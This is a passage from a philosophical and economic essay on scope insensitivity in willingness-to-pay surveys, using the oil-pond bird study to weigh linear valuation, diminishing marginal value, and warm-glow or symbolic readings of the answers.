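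It is hard to deny that a bird's death is just as bad for it whether it dies alone or with thousands of others. The argument depends mainly on the next step, which adds these harms into a total that grows by the same amount with each death. This is a substantive assumption and not just arithmetic, because someone could accept that each death is equally bad for the bird concerned and still deny that the harms add up in this way. A conclusion about WTP also requires the assumption that a person's payment should be proportional to the harm it prevents.

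The best-known statement of the linear view is the slogan "shut up and multiply", from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI. In *Feeling Moral*, on the website Read the Sequences, he offers a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90 per cent chance of saving 500, with a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody. Most people take the certain 400. Yudkowsky thinks this is foolish, because the gamble saves 450 lives on average. He adds that lives saved don't diminish in marginal utility, meaning that the five-hundredth life is worth as much as the first, but that is the point in dispute. If the value of a rescue grew as a power of the number saved, with an exponent below about 0.47, the certain 400 would be the better choice.

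His stronger evidence is that people change their minds when the same options are described as deaths. Most people prefer a 10 per cent chance of 500 deaths to 100 certain deaths. The exponent of 0.32 that one study estimated for the death tolls of wars would produce both choices. It favours the certain rescue when applied to lives saved and the gamble when applied to deaths, because a 10 per cent chance of 500 deaths then counts for only about a sixth as much as 100 certain deaths. A curve like this can't be a settled preference about how many people live, because it reverses the ranking of the same outcomes when the description changes. Simple multiplication keeps the ranking the same, but so would any other rule that depends only on how many people are alive at the end.

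*One Life Against the World*, on the same site, contains a better argument for adding up the value of lives. Two deaf children are asleep on a railway line. A man drags one clear, then stops to drink a Diet Pepsi while the train approaches the other, because he thinks he has already done something of unimaginable value. Almost everyone will agree that his reason to save the second child is as strong as his reason to save the first. The same seems true of a third child and a fourth, and anyone who thinks that the reason eventually weakens should explain where and why. Yudkowsky goes much further, holding that people have a duty to save as many lives as they can, and that someone who knowingly saves one life when he could have saved two is as damned as a murderer. The railway example doesn't support these claims, since saving the second child would require almost no sacrifice from the man.

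More recent defences, popular among effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources), start from the observation that nobody can grieve a million times as much for a million deaths as for one. Many people have cried at a film about a single dying dog, but hardly anyone has cried about tuberculosis, which kills over a million people a year. These writers conclude that we have to rely on principle when our feelings fall short, since each of the million deaths is as real as one we witness. This is a good reason not to judge the value of a large rescue by the strength of our feelings. It removes the most obvious evidence that the values don't add up, though it doesn't prove that they do.

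### The argument from the size of the population

Some people want there to be plenty of birds, and the more there are, the less one extra bird matters to them. Even for these people, value should be almost proportional to number over a small enough range, because a gentle curve is almost straight over a short stretch. A reply in the online discussion *Unbounded linear utility functions?* gives the example of a world with 100 billion birds, of which 10 million drown each year. Saving 200,000 of them must then be worth far more than saving 2,000, unless the value of birds changes very abruptly at just that point.

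The bird survey described 200,000 birds as about 2 per cent of the population, which implies a population of about 10 million. Suppose that the value of the population grows with its logarithm, so that going from 5 to 10 million birds is worth no more than going from 5 to 10 birds. That is steeply diminishing value. Suppose too that 200,000 birds are in danger, and compare saving all of them with saving 2,000:

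ln(10,000,000 ÷ 9,800,000) ÷ ln(9,802,000 ÷ 9,800,000) ≈ 99

Someone who would pay $80 for the smaller rescue should therefore pay about $7,900 for the larger one.

Diamond (1993), in *Testing the Internal Consistency of Contingent Valuation Surveys*, argued that the true ratio should be at least 100. He distinguished two kinds of questionnaire. In one, the danger is fixed and the remedy saves more or fewer of the threatened birds. In the other, the danger varies and the remedy always saves every threatened bird. Diamond took the bird survey to be of the latter kind. If U(x) is the value of having x birds alive and y of them are in danger, the most that a person should pay to save them all is

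WTP(y) = U(x) − U(x − y)

If each extra bird matters less as the population grows, each further death matters more as the population shrinks. A programme that prevents 200,000 deaths prevents these worse losses as well as the milder ones, so its value grows slightly faster than the number of birds saved. With the logarithmic curve, the ratio is 101. Diamond compares this with insurance, where a person pays more than twice as much to insure fully against a loss twice as large, but less than twice as much to double the cover against a fixed loss. He applied the test to the bird survey and two studies of wilderness areas, and the answers did not come close to meeting it in any of the three.

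One objection Carson cites is that Diamond treats saving birds from oil as equivalent to adding birds to the population. But anyone who avoids Diamond's argument because she cares about the birds in the ponds, not how many birds exist, has to answer the argument from each bird instead.

Diminishing value could explain the survey's answers only if it diminished very fast. For an offer to rise smoothly from $80 for 2,000 birds to $88 for 200,000, the value of saving one more bird would have to halve about every 580 birds. Nobody knows the size of a population of 10 million nearly that accurately. A sharp threshold would not explain the answers either. Suppose someone cares only whether this year's deaths stay below a certain figure, and her uncertainty about the toll is spread evenly over a range of 2 million that includes it. Saving 2,000 birds then has about a 0.1 per cent chance of bringing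 deaths below that figure, and saving 200,000 has about a 10 per cent chance. Because of her uncertainty, the value of saving birds is again proportional to the number saved.

A similar result holds in population ethics. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and a non-additive one does not simply add up the value of each life. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) contains proofs that several types of non-additive axiology come to agree with additive ones as the number of unaffected people grows. The view that average welfare is what matters gives a simple illustration. If n people with welfare w join a population of Z people whose average welfare is a, the average changes by

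n × (w − a) ÷ (Z + n)

When Z is enormous compared with n, this is almost exactly proportional to n, so someone who rejects adding in theory may still have to add in practice. But the value of each unit may differ from its value in a plain sum. Here each new life counts for w − a, so a good life below the average counts as a loss.

### Proportional to which answer?

Both arguments concern ratios. They tell the shopper that the larger rescue is worth about a hundred times as much as the smaller one, and nothing about what either is worth in dollars. To get a price, she has to keep one of her answers and change the others, or compromise between them. The table takes the survey's three averages as if one person had given them all:

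| What fixes the price | Price per bird | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 for 2,000 | $0.04 | $80 | $800 | $8,000 |
| $78 for 20,000 | $0.0039 | $7.80 | $78 | $780 |
| $88 for 200,000 | $0.00044 | $0.88 | $8.80 | $88 |
| Best fit in dollars | $0.0005 | $0.96 | $9.56 | $96 |
| Best fit in logarithms | $0.004 | $8.19 | $82 | $819 |

The prices in the first and third rows differ by a factor of about 90. Any of the five prices makes the answers proportional, so consistency is no reason to prefer one to another.

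Statistics doesn't help much either. The usual way to fit a line is to minimize the sum of the squared errors. If the line has to pass through zero and the errors are in dollars, the answer for 200,000 birds gets 99 per cent of the weight, because a small change in the price per bird changes the total most at that quantity. If the errors are in logarithms, a given percentage error counts equally at every quantity, and the result is the geometric mean of the three prices per bird. Choosing between these methods would make sense if shoppers had a true price per bird in mind and we knew how their answers strayed from it. But if they gave about $80 whatever the number of birds, there was no such price to estimate.

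Valuation by prototype widens the range further. If the shopper pictured only one exhausted bird, $80 is arguably her answer for a single bird. At that price, 2,000 birds are worth $160,000 and 200,000 are worth $16 million. Few people would accept these figures. But if the number 2,000 played no part in her answer, it is hard to say why one should multiply from 2,000 birds rather than from one.

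### Multiply or divide

One of Yudkowsky's readers noticed the same inconsistency in his own feelings and corrected it in the opposite direction. He was uninterested in a murder case that fascinated many people around him. He reasoned that because his concern for humanity as a whole was limited, it made little sense to care much about any random individual he came across. He called this "shut up and divide", since he divided his concern for the population by its size instead of multiplying his concern for one person, as Yudkowsky does. In the bird survey, multiplying means keeping the $80 for 2,000 birds, and dividing means keeping the $88 for 200,000. Both results are linear, so the argument for linearity gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

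Some people try to break the tie by appealing to what they wish they wanted. They often don't want to help strangers but wish they did, and they find no matching wish to care less. That may well settle the matter for them, but it can't for the man who divided unless he has the same wish.

Another proposal is to trust human feelings about small numbers, because they evolved in groups of at most a few hundred people, and to extend them to large numbers by calculation. But people in those groups also seem to have cared much less about neighbouring groups, and sometimes raided them. If feelings are trustworthy because they evolved in those conditions, there is as much reason to extend this indifference to outsiders as to extend kindness within the group.

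A better reason to multiply is that people can form some idea of what is happening to a single bird in an oil pond, while their feeling about 200,000 birds contains no further information about any of them. If valuation by prototype is right, it is only the same feeling again. The single case therefore looks like better evidence of how bad a death is. But this is a reason to trust people's view of how bad the death is for the bird, not the dollar amount they attach to it. In the seabird experiment at the Exploratorium, visitors' offers varied sevenfold with the sum that the researchers first mentioned. And a defender of dividing can say that most of the $80 bought a warm glow, which Diamond himself suspects dominates answers about the environment. If so, a shopper who multiplies by a hundred is mostly multiplying the value of her own satisfaction.

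### Value that diminishes

Some economists deny that the flat answers need a repair at all. Rollins and Lyke (1997), in *The Case for Diminishing Marginal Existence Values*, asked Canadians about new national parks in remote northern regions. Biologists had divided Canada into 39 ecological regions, of which 29 already had a national park. Different groups voted on a one-time tax to create one, two, four or all ten of the missing parks. Among those who voted in favour, only 3 per cent thought that they might ever visit, so the answers mostly concern existence value. The postal survey gave these estimates in Canadian dollars:

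| New parks | WTP | Value of each park added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $114.66 | $114.66 |
| 2 | $147.17 | $32.51 |
| 4 | $211.33 | $32.08 |
| 10 | $212.45 | $0.19 |

The elasticity is 0.44 from one park to four, which is one of the higher figures in this literature, but below 0.01 from four to ten. A researcher who had tested only one of these ranges would have reported either a clear success or complete insensitivity, depending on which. Rollins and Lyke also considered whether the last six parks seemed worthless because the questionnaire described only the first four in detail. That explanation fails because people who had read none of the detailed descriptions valued all ten parks at $218, and people who had read all four valued them at $216.

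Their results make it believable that each additional park adds less value. Each new park protects an example of a different kind of landscape, and ten parks would complete the system, so the change is large compared with what already exists. The drop after the fourth park is still surprisingly abrupt. In a telephone survey, the last six parks added $34 in total, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. Lopes and Kipperberg similarly found that the response to the size of the Lofoten oil spill became clearer when they assumed diminishing marginal utility.

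Rollins and Lyke extend the idea to the bird survey, suggesting that all three quantities may lie on the flat upper part of the curve. This is much less convincing. If the curve describes how much people value having more birds alive, extra birds add almost nothing on its flat part, so people should have offered close to zero to save 2,000. To get $80 for 2,000 and $88 for 200,000, the curve must start again from zero with each rescue programme, rise steeply for the first birds saved and then level off. It would then describe the value of the programme, or of taking part in it. People may reasonably value that, but the diminishing value of extra birds doesn't explain it.

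The same difficulty affects the most general defence of flat answers, a proof that standard theory allows people's answers to show almost no response to quantity. In *The scope trials*, Amiran and Hagen (2010) base the proof on "directionally bounded" utility functions, which roughly means that more and more of one thing can make a person only so much better off. They conclude that a survey shouldn't automatically be rejected for failing a scope test. For the birds, however, a person would have to reach her limit after a couple of thousand rescues in a population of 10 million, which isn't likely just because theory allows it.

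### What a rescue is worth and what one person should pay

A villager who gives $50 when a neighbour's house burns down will probably not give $1,000 when twenty houses burn down, but she can still think the larger fire is twenty times as bad. Making value proportional to number is more plausible as a claim about how good or bad outcomes are than as a rule for how much one person should spend.

A household budget hardly matters at $80, but it does at $8,000, which is 16 per cent of a $50,000 income. At 4 cents a bird, a shopper should value the lives of all 100 billion birds on earth at $4 billion, far more than she has. If she instead decides that she would give at most $50,000 to save them all, a proportional payment is ten cents for 200,000 birds and a tenth of a cent for 2,000. So her payments can't be proportional over the whole range unless they are tiny at the lower end. A sensible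 rule would let them rise with the number of birds at first and level off as they began to take a serious share of her income.

The most she should pay also depends on what it costs to save birds elsewhere. If another charity saves birds just as effectively for a cent each, she shouldn't pay more than $20 to save 2,000 of them through the programme in the survey, or more than $2,000 to save 200,000. These limits are proportional to the number of birds and don't depend on the strength of her feelings, which is an advantage over picking one of the survey answers. But they only help her decide where to give, not how much to give to birds in the first place.

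Suppose that she has decided to give birds $80 a year, and that no other charity can save them for less than 4 cents each. Then $80 is the most she will pay for any of the three programmes, even if she thinks the largest is worth a hundred times as much as the smallest. This is Randall and Hoehn's small-budget explanation, adapted to fit the survey's answers. Its weakness is that it assumes a fixed budget. If she learns that her money could save a hundred times as many birds as she had expected, she has some reason to give more and spend less on herself. If her budget stays the same however many birds it could save, she is still insensitive to quantity when she sets it.

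### Harms to different individuals

Some philosophers deny that harms to different people add up to a larger harm. John Taurek argued in 1977 that they do not, because nobody suffers the total. If many people each have a mild headache, nobody has a migraine as a result. In his main example, one person needs a whole supply of a drug to survive, and five others need a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance.

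Most people find this very hard to accept, and it gives the shopper little help anyway. Taurek's cases are conflicts, in which saving some people means letting others die. In the bird survey, nobody has to abandon the 2,000 birds to save the 200,000. Each additional bird is another individual she could help, like the second child on the railway line. Taurek's view might let her keep her money, but it doesn't explain why the next 198,000 birds should be worth only another $8 to her when the first 2,000 were worth $80. He also thought that numbers count when someone rescues valuable objects from a fire, so even on his view, anyone who values birds as one might value a collection, and not for the birds' own sake, should count them.

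T. M. Scanlon's objection is more limited. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines a technician, Jones, trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones however many millions are watching. But he allows numbers to decide between equally serious harms, so he would save the larger of two groups facing death.

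Yudkowsky rejects this position in *Feeling Moral*. He argues that if a hiccup is bad at all, some number of hiccups must be worse than one person's being torn apart by sharks, "on pain of decision-theoretic incoherence". That isn't correct. Suppose that each further hiccup adds less badness than the last, that the total for all hiccups never exceeds 1, and that the shark attack has a badness of 2. Someone with these values can maximize expected utility without inconsistency, and no number of hiccups will outweigh the sharks. The standard axioms of decision theory require a person to have a utility function, but it doesn't have to be a sum over hiccups.

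Alex Voorhoeve has since worked out a middle position. In a 2014 article on competing claims, he proposes adding up different people's claims but ignoring any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim on the other side. On this view, enough people facing paralysis could outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with sore throats could.

Scanlon's and Voorhoeve's views both allow us to add up dead birds, since all the birds face the same harm, so neither view conflicts with making value proportional to number when we compare 2,000 deaths with 200,000. The views do affect how we compare birds with money. If a bird's claim to its life were far stronger or far weaker than a household's claim to keep $80, then under Voorhoeve's rule we would ignore the weaker claims, however many birds or households had them. The result depends on how we compare a bird's life with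 $80, which making value proportional to number doesn't settle.

### Gambles on vast numbers

The most serious problems for linear value arise with very large numbers. Suppose humanity could either continue with ten billion people for certain, or gamble on a one in ten chance of a thousand billion equally happy people and a nine in ten chance of immediate extinction. If value is proportional to the number of people, the gamble has ten times the expected value, so anyone maximizing expected value should take it, but almost nobody would.

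If value has no upper limit, a large enough outcome can justify a choice however improbable that outcome is. In the problem known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magical powers to harm some unimaginably large number of people. As long as the probability of his story doesn't shrink as fast as the number of victims grows, some number is large enough to make paying him the better choice. Some defenders of linear value argue that the probability does shrink that fast, because hardly anyone could be in a position to affect so many others. Critics answer that the probabilities would then be so small that no evidence could persuade us, even if the stranger tore open the sky. The original post in *Unbounded linear utility functions?* concludes from such cases that value should have an upper limit. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice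 also imply a bounded utility function, so one can't dismiss the limit as just a failure to think about numbers.

Some people accept the gambles and suspect that refusing them is itself scope insensitivity, since ten billion and a thousand billion people both register as "a vast number". That may explain part of the refusal, but probably not all of it. In the choice about humanity's future, people can easily understand a 90 per cent chance of extinction, and they can object to it without misjudging how much larger the other population would be.

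In any case, one can refuse these gambles without giving up the result about the birds. The argument from the size of the population requires value to be nearly straight only over small changes, and these gambles involve enormous ones. Suppose that the value of a population of n people is

n ÷ (n + 10 billion)

which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. Ten billion people for certain then have a value of 0.5, while the gamble has an expected value of only about 0.1, so the person refuses it. Yet in a population of ten billion, the same formula makes saving 200,000 people worth a hundred times as much as saving 2,000, to within about a thousandth of one per cent. The post in *Unbounded linear utility functions?* comes close to the same position. Its author rejects unlimited linear value but accepts that scope insensitivity is real, and suspects that people's natural valuations level off far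 too early.

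## Reading the answers as expressions of symbolic value

Someone could agree that saving 200,000 birds is a hundred times as good as saving 2,000 and still reasonably offer about $80 for either, if the $80 is for something besides the birds. Defenders of flat answers have made at least four suggestions about what that might be. People often group them together as "warm glow" or "symbolic giving", but they differ on what is being valued and how much the number of birds matters.

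### What the money might be for

A respondent may be paying for a feeling. Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, called this the purchase of moral satisfaction. They asked people how much personal satisfaction they would get from contributing to various causes, and the causes rated highly tended to attract the highest offers.

Economists usually speak of warm glow and trace the idea to James Andreoni, who was trying to explain a puzzle about charity. Suppose that a donor cares only about her own consumption, x, and the total that everyone gives to the birds, G. If the government takes $10 from her in tax and passes it to the birds, she should cut her own gift by exactly $10, because that restores both x and G to the levels she had chosen. Public grants to a charity would then displace private gifts dollar for dollar. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to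 public goods*, considered that implausible, and in practice private gifts usually fall by much less. His solution was to let the donor also value her own gift, g:

u(x, G, g)

A tax is now a poor substitute for a gift, because it adds to G but not to g. Someone who cares a lot about g and very little about G will give roughly the same amount for 2,000 birds as for 200,000.

The formula does not explain why she values giving. In *The Economics of Warm Glow*, Nunes and Onofri define warm glow as a feeling of moral satisfaction and distinguish an ego-driven kind from a socially oriented one. In both kinds, the value lies in the giver's state of mind.

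A respondent might instead be paying her share. Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, contrast a purchase model of willingness to pay with a contribution model. In their example, someone states the most she would give to prevent starvation in Africa this year. On the purchase model, she means the highest cost to her household at which she would still prefer a complete end to famine to the present situation. Kahneman and Ritov find this far-fetched. They think it more natural to suppose that she expects some relief to arrive anyway, doesn't expect it to be complete, and sees her own money as a tiny part of a large total.

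Kahneman and Ritov explain the contribution by the warm glow it gives, but a person can also contribute without enjoying it, as people do when a colleague collects for a leaving present. The value then lies in doing her part, though that makes sense only because the birds are worth saving. If netting a pond costs the same however many birds land on it, her share needn't rise with the number of birds. Still, nobody who had tried to work out a fair share would arrive at the survey's figures. If 100 million households each paid $80, they would raise $8 billion, or $4 million for each of 2,000 birds.

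The philosopher Robert Nozick offered a third account in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). An act can stand for something beyond its effects, and the person who performs it may then credit the act with some of the value of what it stands for. Nozick suggested, for example, that a minimum wage law may symbolize helping the poor, which can win it support whatever it does for their incomes. He proposed judging a decision by a weighted sum:

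value = (weight × expected effects) + (weight × value as evidence) + (weight × symbolic utility)

The middle term covers what the act indicates about the world or the person, even if the act doesn't cause it. For the shopper, paying the $80 might stand for being someone who doesn't let animals drown in oil. The value then lies in the act, and the number of birds may matter only through the expected effects, to which she may give little weight.

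Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) locates the value in the birds themselves. Anderson thinks that we value different things in different ways, such as love, respect, admiration or mere use, and that an act is rational when it adequately expresses the attitude its object deserves. Outcomes matter because we care about the individuals they affect. A payment for the birds is therefore right if it expresses a fitting concern for them. But this doesn't support using the survey to price birds. Anderson objects to measuring the value of nature by WTP because doing so treats nature as a commodity, when people may properly value it in another way.

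Two imaginary cases help distinguish these accounts. In one, a free pill would give the shopper the same satisfaction as paying. In the other, a rich donor will give $80 if she doesn't, so her payment makes no difference to the birds.

| What the payment is | Where the value lies | Still a reason to pay, given the pill? | Still a reason to pay, given the rich donor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A purchase of moral satisfaction | Her feeling | No | Yes, if she would still feel it |
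| A fair contribution | Doing her part | Yes | Yes, if the share is hers to pay |
| An act with symbolic utility | The act | Yes | Yes |
| An adequate expression of how she values birds | The birds | Yes | Doubtful, since the money helps no bird |

### One value for the act, another for each bird

A simple formula gives the act and the birds a value each:

WTP = S + vN

Here S is what the act of paying is worth to her, v is what each saved bird is worth to her, and N is the number of birds. In the straight line that best fits the survey's three averages, S is about $78.56 and v is about $0.0000465. The line gives offers of $78.65, $79.49 and $87.87, each within $1.50 of the real average.

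The linear repair amounts to setting S at zero, which is why it left a choice between prices per bird that differed by a factor of 90. If S can be above zero, the answers hardly conflict. The shopper values birds in proportion to their number, as the repair requires, but the birds account for only 9 cents of her offer for 2,000 and $9.31 of her offer for 200,000. So the flat pattern is coherent if S is a real value.

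Three averages can't show that the answers express symbolic value. A line with two adjustable numbers will pass close to almost any three points that are nearly level. A logarithmic curve that starts at $78 and adds $4 for each tenfold increase in birds also comes within $4 of every average. People who pictured a single oil-soaked bird and named a sum to match their feeling would give much the same answers without placing any value on the act.

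Asking about larger numbers of birds would distinguish these possibilities. For 10 million birds, S + vN gives $544, the logarithmic curve gives about $93, and someone who ignores the number would still offer about $80.

Anyone who uses the formula to defend the shopper's answers as coherent also has to accept that she is almost indifferent to any particular bird. If v is $0.0000465, a bird is worth to her about 1/860 of the 4 cents that her offer for 2,000 seemed to imply, and the whole population of 10 million is worth $465. The birds would count for as much as the gesture only in a programme that saved about 1.7 million of them.

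The formula does offer a good defence against the adding-up test, which assumes that people value having a good and not the act of paying for it. If people value paying, those who learn that one programme is already secure will still offer a full S for the other, because they haven't yet paid for anything. With two programmes that save 2,000 birds each, the joint offer is S + 4,000v, or $78.74, while the separate offers add up to 2S + 4,000v, or $157.30, so the answers fail the test even though nobody has made a mistake. In Diamond's wilderness experiments, people did offer about as much to protect another area when the first was already safe. A feeling about one typical wilderness would produce the same result, so the defence removes an objection to the symbolic reading but gives little evidence for it.

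### What moves people to offer money

In *How people respond to contingent valuation questions* (1994), Schkade and Payne had people talk through their answers to the bird questionnaire. People seemed to piece their answers together from several different thoughts. Among other things, some felt that they ought to pay their part of what the remedy would cost, and some wanted to show that they cared about the environment more broadly.

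Both motives make the number of birds less important, so this is direct evidence that some people were not simply pricing a quantity of birds. But if people offer $80 to express concern for the environment in general, they would offer the same $80 for whales. And if they come up with the sum only when asked, they may not have had a value S beforehand. That second worry isn't decisive, since people often discover what they think about something only when they have to answer a question about it.

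Other evidence supports the idea that stated WTP is a contribution. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* reports a test of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's account of altruism, in which people feel obliged to act when they see that others will otherwise suffer and that they are responsible for preventing it. The account explained stated WTP for environmental quality, except when the payments were taxes. Kahneman and Ritov's museum visitors also seem to have cared about who was responsible for paying. They rated toxic spills the most important of 37 problems, but spills ranked only 30th by the share of visitors who would contribute anything. Those who did contribute were relatively generous. Kahneman and Ritov suspect that many of those who gave nothing were protesting, because they didn't think taxpayers were responsible for a solution.

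The same visitors behaved as if any cause they supported deserved a respectable sum. Spanish moss had the lowest average of any cause, and only a quarter of the visitors would pay to protect it. But those visitors offered about half as much for it as they typically offered to the causes they supported. With very large offers capped at $100, more than two thirds of the causes had averages between $5 and $16. A large S would produce this narrow range. Kahneman and Ritov conclude instead that WTP must be a poor measure of the values of public goods, because those values surely differ by more than that.

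One of their experiments does rule out a fixed S. Some visitors read that pollution was making reptiles on the Mexican coast infertile, while others read the same about sea turtles or lizards. A programme for reptiles includes the turtles, so if S is the same for each programme and no animal has negative value, visitors should offer at least as much for reptiles as for turtles. They offered more for turtles. They also offered more to tackle a rise in myeloma, a cancer, among the young than a rise in myeloma generally. The effect on offers was statistically significant across the two problems. Each visitor saw only one version, though, and someone who reads "reptiles" may not think of turtles. A defender of the symbolic reading can say that a turtle is a better emblem than a reptile. But S then depends on the emblem's appeal, which makes it harder to describe the payment as a settled commitment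 to the animals on that coast.

The clearest sign that people value the act of giving comes from a laboratory experiment with real money. Participants could give some of their money to a charity, but the experimenters reduced their own contribution by the same amount, so the charity received the same total whatever anyone gave. About 57 per cent of participants gave something, and gifts averaged 20 per cent of the money they had received. A donor who cared only about how much the charity received would have kept all the money. Some participants may have misunderstood the arrangement or wanted to look generous, but misunderstanding is unlikely to explain so many gifts.

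That experiment can't show whether the answers reflect a feeling or express symbolic value. In a survey on cleaner transport fuel, the people who got the most warm glow from voting for it were those who had previously cared less about the environment. Those who had cared more were willing to pay more once the researchers subtracted the warm glow. This hints that the extra money from warm glow reflects a feeling, since money that expressed what people stand for would probably come mainly from those who already cared.

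*Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) presents the most direct challenge to this reading. The results of its 11 experiments were generally inconsistent with the idea that people neglect quantity because they see the task as a contribution, get a warm glow from taking part or have a fixed budget for such things. Baron and Greene favour an explanation based on prominence, in which the type of good stands out and people give too little weight to its quantity. In one experiment, people also seemed to think only of the good in the question, not of others of the same type.

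This is consistent with the laboratory experiment, because a shopper can enjoy giving and also overlook the number of birds. But if Baron and Greene are right, most of S in the formula comes from shoppers overlooking N, and the fitted $78.56 greatly overstates the value of the gesture.

### A wedding ring and a one-cent tip

Some objects clearly have symbolic value. In *The semantic side of decision making*, Medin, Schwartz and colleagues (1999) asked 18 students to imagine they were married and say how much money would persuade them to trade their wedding ring for an identical one. Sixteen said that no amount would, although the offers went up to $1 million. One student explained that it was "not a money issue but a meaning issue". Students were much more willing to trade when the question described the object only as a gold ring.

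Psychologists use the term "protected value" for a value that people refuse to trade for money, and Medin and colleagues note that some people treat environmental goods this way. That explains why some people reject the survey question altogether. It doesn't by itself explain an offer of $80, but a person who would refuse to sell the birds at any price might still contribute to their rescue, because paying to protect something is not the same as selling it.

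The $80 looks much less settled than the attachment to the ring, since anchors changed the Exploratorium visitors' offers for seabirds sevenfold. A defender can fairly reply that convention often sets the size of a sincere gesture, as when wedding guests want to know what others are spending on presents. But the amount would then reflect the custom, not how much birds mean to the shopper. Custom also can't be the whole explanation, because anchors shifted guesses about the height of a redwood too.

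Survey respondents also don't have to pay what they say they would. In an experiment on donations to a project of the conservation charity WWF, people's hypothetical answers implied a higher WTP than their choices with real money, while for a restaurant voucher there was no such gap. If people pay to express a commitment, saying that they would pay expresses it less well than paying.

Medin and colleagues also show that the meaning of a payment may not match its amount. Of 33 students who imagined waiting on tables, 29 would rather get no tip than a tip of one cent, because the cent is an insult. In another scenario, a man gave $500 to Princeton University. When he was a shoe salesman, 92 per cent of the ratings were positive. When he was a billionaire, only 20 per cent were, but this rose to 75 per cent if he gave a first edition worth $500 instead of cash. So people judge a gift by the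 intentions they infer from it, and for cash that inference depends heavily on what the giver could have afforded.

These results support the claim that people pay to convey something, but they don't support paying the same amount when needs differ. If people judge a gift by what the giver could easily have done, they may also think less of someone who learns that a hundred times as many birds are in danger and doesn't consider giving more.

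### Why boredom is not an error

The reader of Yudkowsky's who preferred dividing to multiplying has also compared scope insensitivity with boredom. Most people would pay to see a film, but not nearly a hundred times as much to see it a hundred times, and the same is true of saving one stranger and saving a hundred. Yudkowsky treats boredom as a gift of evolution but scope insensitivity as a mistake. The reader doubts that it is a mistake in arithmetic, because it begins with numbers as low as two, which the brain handles with little trouble elsewhere. He suspects that both patterns are adaptations.

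That wouldn't settle whether either deserves to be kept. His distinction between feelings and decisions is more useful. A second viewing of a film gives less pleasure than the first, and saving two lives doesn't feel twice as good as saving one. Decisions about rewatching a film should follow the feeling, because we value watching it only for what we get out of it. Whether decisions about lives should follow our feelings depends on whether lives have value apart from those feelings. He therefore proposes a test: an argument for valuing lives in proportion to their number should not apply equally well to watching the same film repeatedly. The argument that strangers' lives are valuable because saving them feels good fails this test, because watching a good film feels good too.

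The argument based on what each bird gains still holds. The hundredth bird gains as much from its rescue as the first, while the viewer gets less from the hundredth showing of the film. The cases would be parallel if the shopper saved the same bird a hundred times, or if the viewer saw a hundred different films. Someone who loves films may well pay nearly a hundred times as much for a hundred different films as for one.

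However, moral satisfaction may level off as the number of birds rises, just as pleasure in a film levels off with repeated viewing. If the shopper is paying for that satisfaction, it is no error to pay little for a small increase in it.

But unlike the pleasure of a film, moral satisfaction comes, for most donors, from believing that they have done some good. If the shopper later learned that her cheque had been lost and had saved no birds, she would hardly think she had got what she paid for. So someone who gets a glow from helping birds usually has a reason to care about N as well, and the glow can't be the only thing she values.

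Not everyone endorses their boredom. A music lover may regret that his favourite piece no longer moves him, and a wife may wish she were as much in love as she once was. So the fact that a feeling levels off doesn't tell us whether the levelling off is part of what someone values or a limitation they would remove if they could.

### Whether a symbol can ignore the birds

If a man sends his sick sister money for medicine every month to show his devotion but never asks whether it is enough, the payments seem a poor sign of devotion. A similar objection applies to the shopper's $80. It is supposed to show that she cares about birds, but caring about birds surely includes caring how many drown. If she really doesn't mind whether the programme saves 2,000 or 200,000, it is unclear what the payment symbolizes.

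The objection is most serious for anyone who relies on Anderson's theory, which requires the payment to express a fitting concern for the birds themselves. It is hard to see how a payment could do this adequately if the giver never considered how many birds she was helping. Nozick's theory is more permissive, since it lets a person give the symbol as much weight as she likes, but the symbol must still stand for something she values.

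A good reply is that people can make the same gesture for a small loss and a large one without being indifferent to the difference. A town may hold a minute's silence for two dead miners and also for two hundred. Nobody thinks the second silence should last a hundred minutes, or that the town doesn't care how many died. The shopper may likewise show her concern for numbers in other ways, such as being more upset about the larger disaster or choosing the larger programme when she can support only one.

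The minute of silence shows that people can care about how many died even if their gesture stays the same. But a longer silence can't help the dead, while more money may save more birds. If each extra minute of silence could rescue another miner, it would seem very strange to stop after one.

Another reply is that the shopper may be paying to condemn the carelessness of leaving waste oil uncovered, which is equally bad whether 2,000 birds land in it or 200,000. The study of punitive damages that Kahneman and colleagues describe offers some support, because people were equally outraged by a firm's conduct whether the harm was mild or severe. But the punishment they wanted and the damages they would award did depend on the severity of the harm. So even when people use dollars to express condemnation, they don't necessarily ignore the consequences. And if the shopper's $80 expresses only condemnation,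 it doesn't measure how much she values the birds.

Another problem with the formula is that the total payment depends on how the work is divided into programmes. Suppose a charity offers to save 200,000 birds, and the shopper would pay $87.87. If the charity relabels its work as a hundred programmes that save 2,000 birds each, and every programme earns its own S, she will pay $78.65 for each programme, or about $7,865 in total, for the same birds.

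The natural answer is that she needs to express her commitment only once. After she has paid S for the first programme, another 2,000 birds are worth only 9 cents to her. This restores consistency and resembles the survey in which protection from oil spills was worth $85 alone but $0.29 as part of a wider programme. But people don't generally behave as if they had a single S to spend. Kahneman and Ritov's visitors considered about ten causes in a row, and their offers didn't decline, though they had been told to consider each problem separately. In another study, people valued five environmental programmes in random order. They offered much more for a programme when it came first than when it came later, but their offers didn't keep falling after the second programme.

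She could also pay one S for each distinct cause, which would let her support both birds and refugees. She would then need a rule for deciding when two programmes belong to the same cause. Programmes to save birds in Texas ponds and in Oklahoma ponds presumably do, because the birds are alike and face the same danger. Her rule should depend on facts of this kind, not on the charity's labels.

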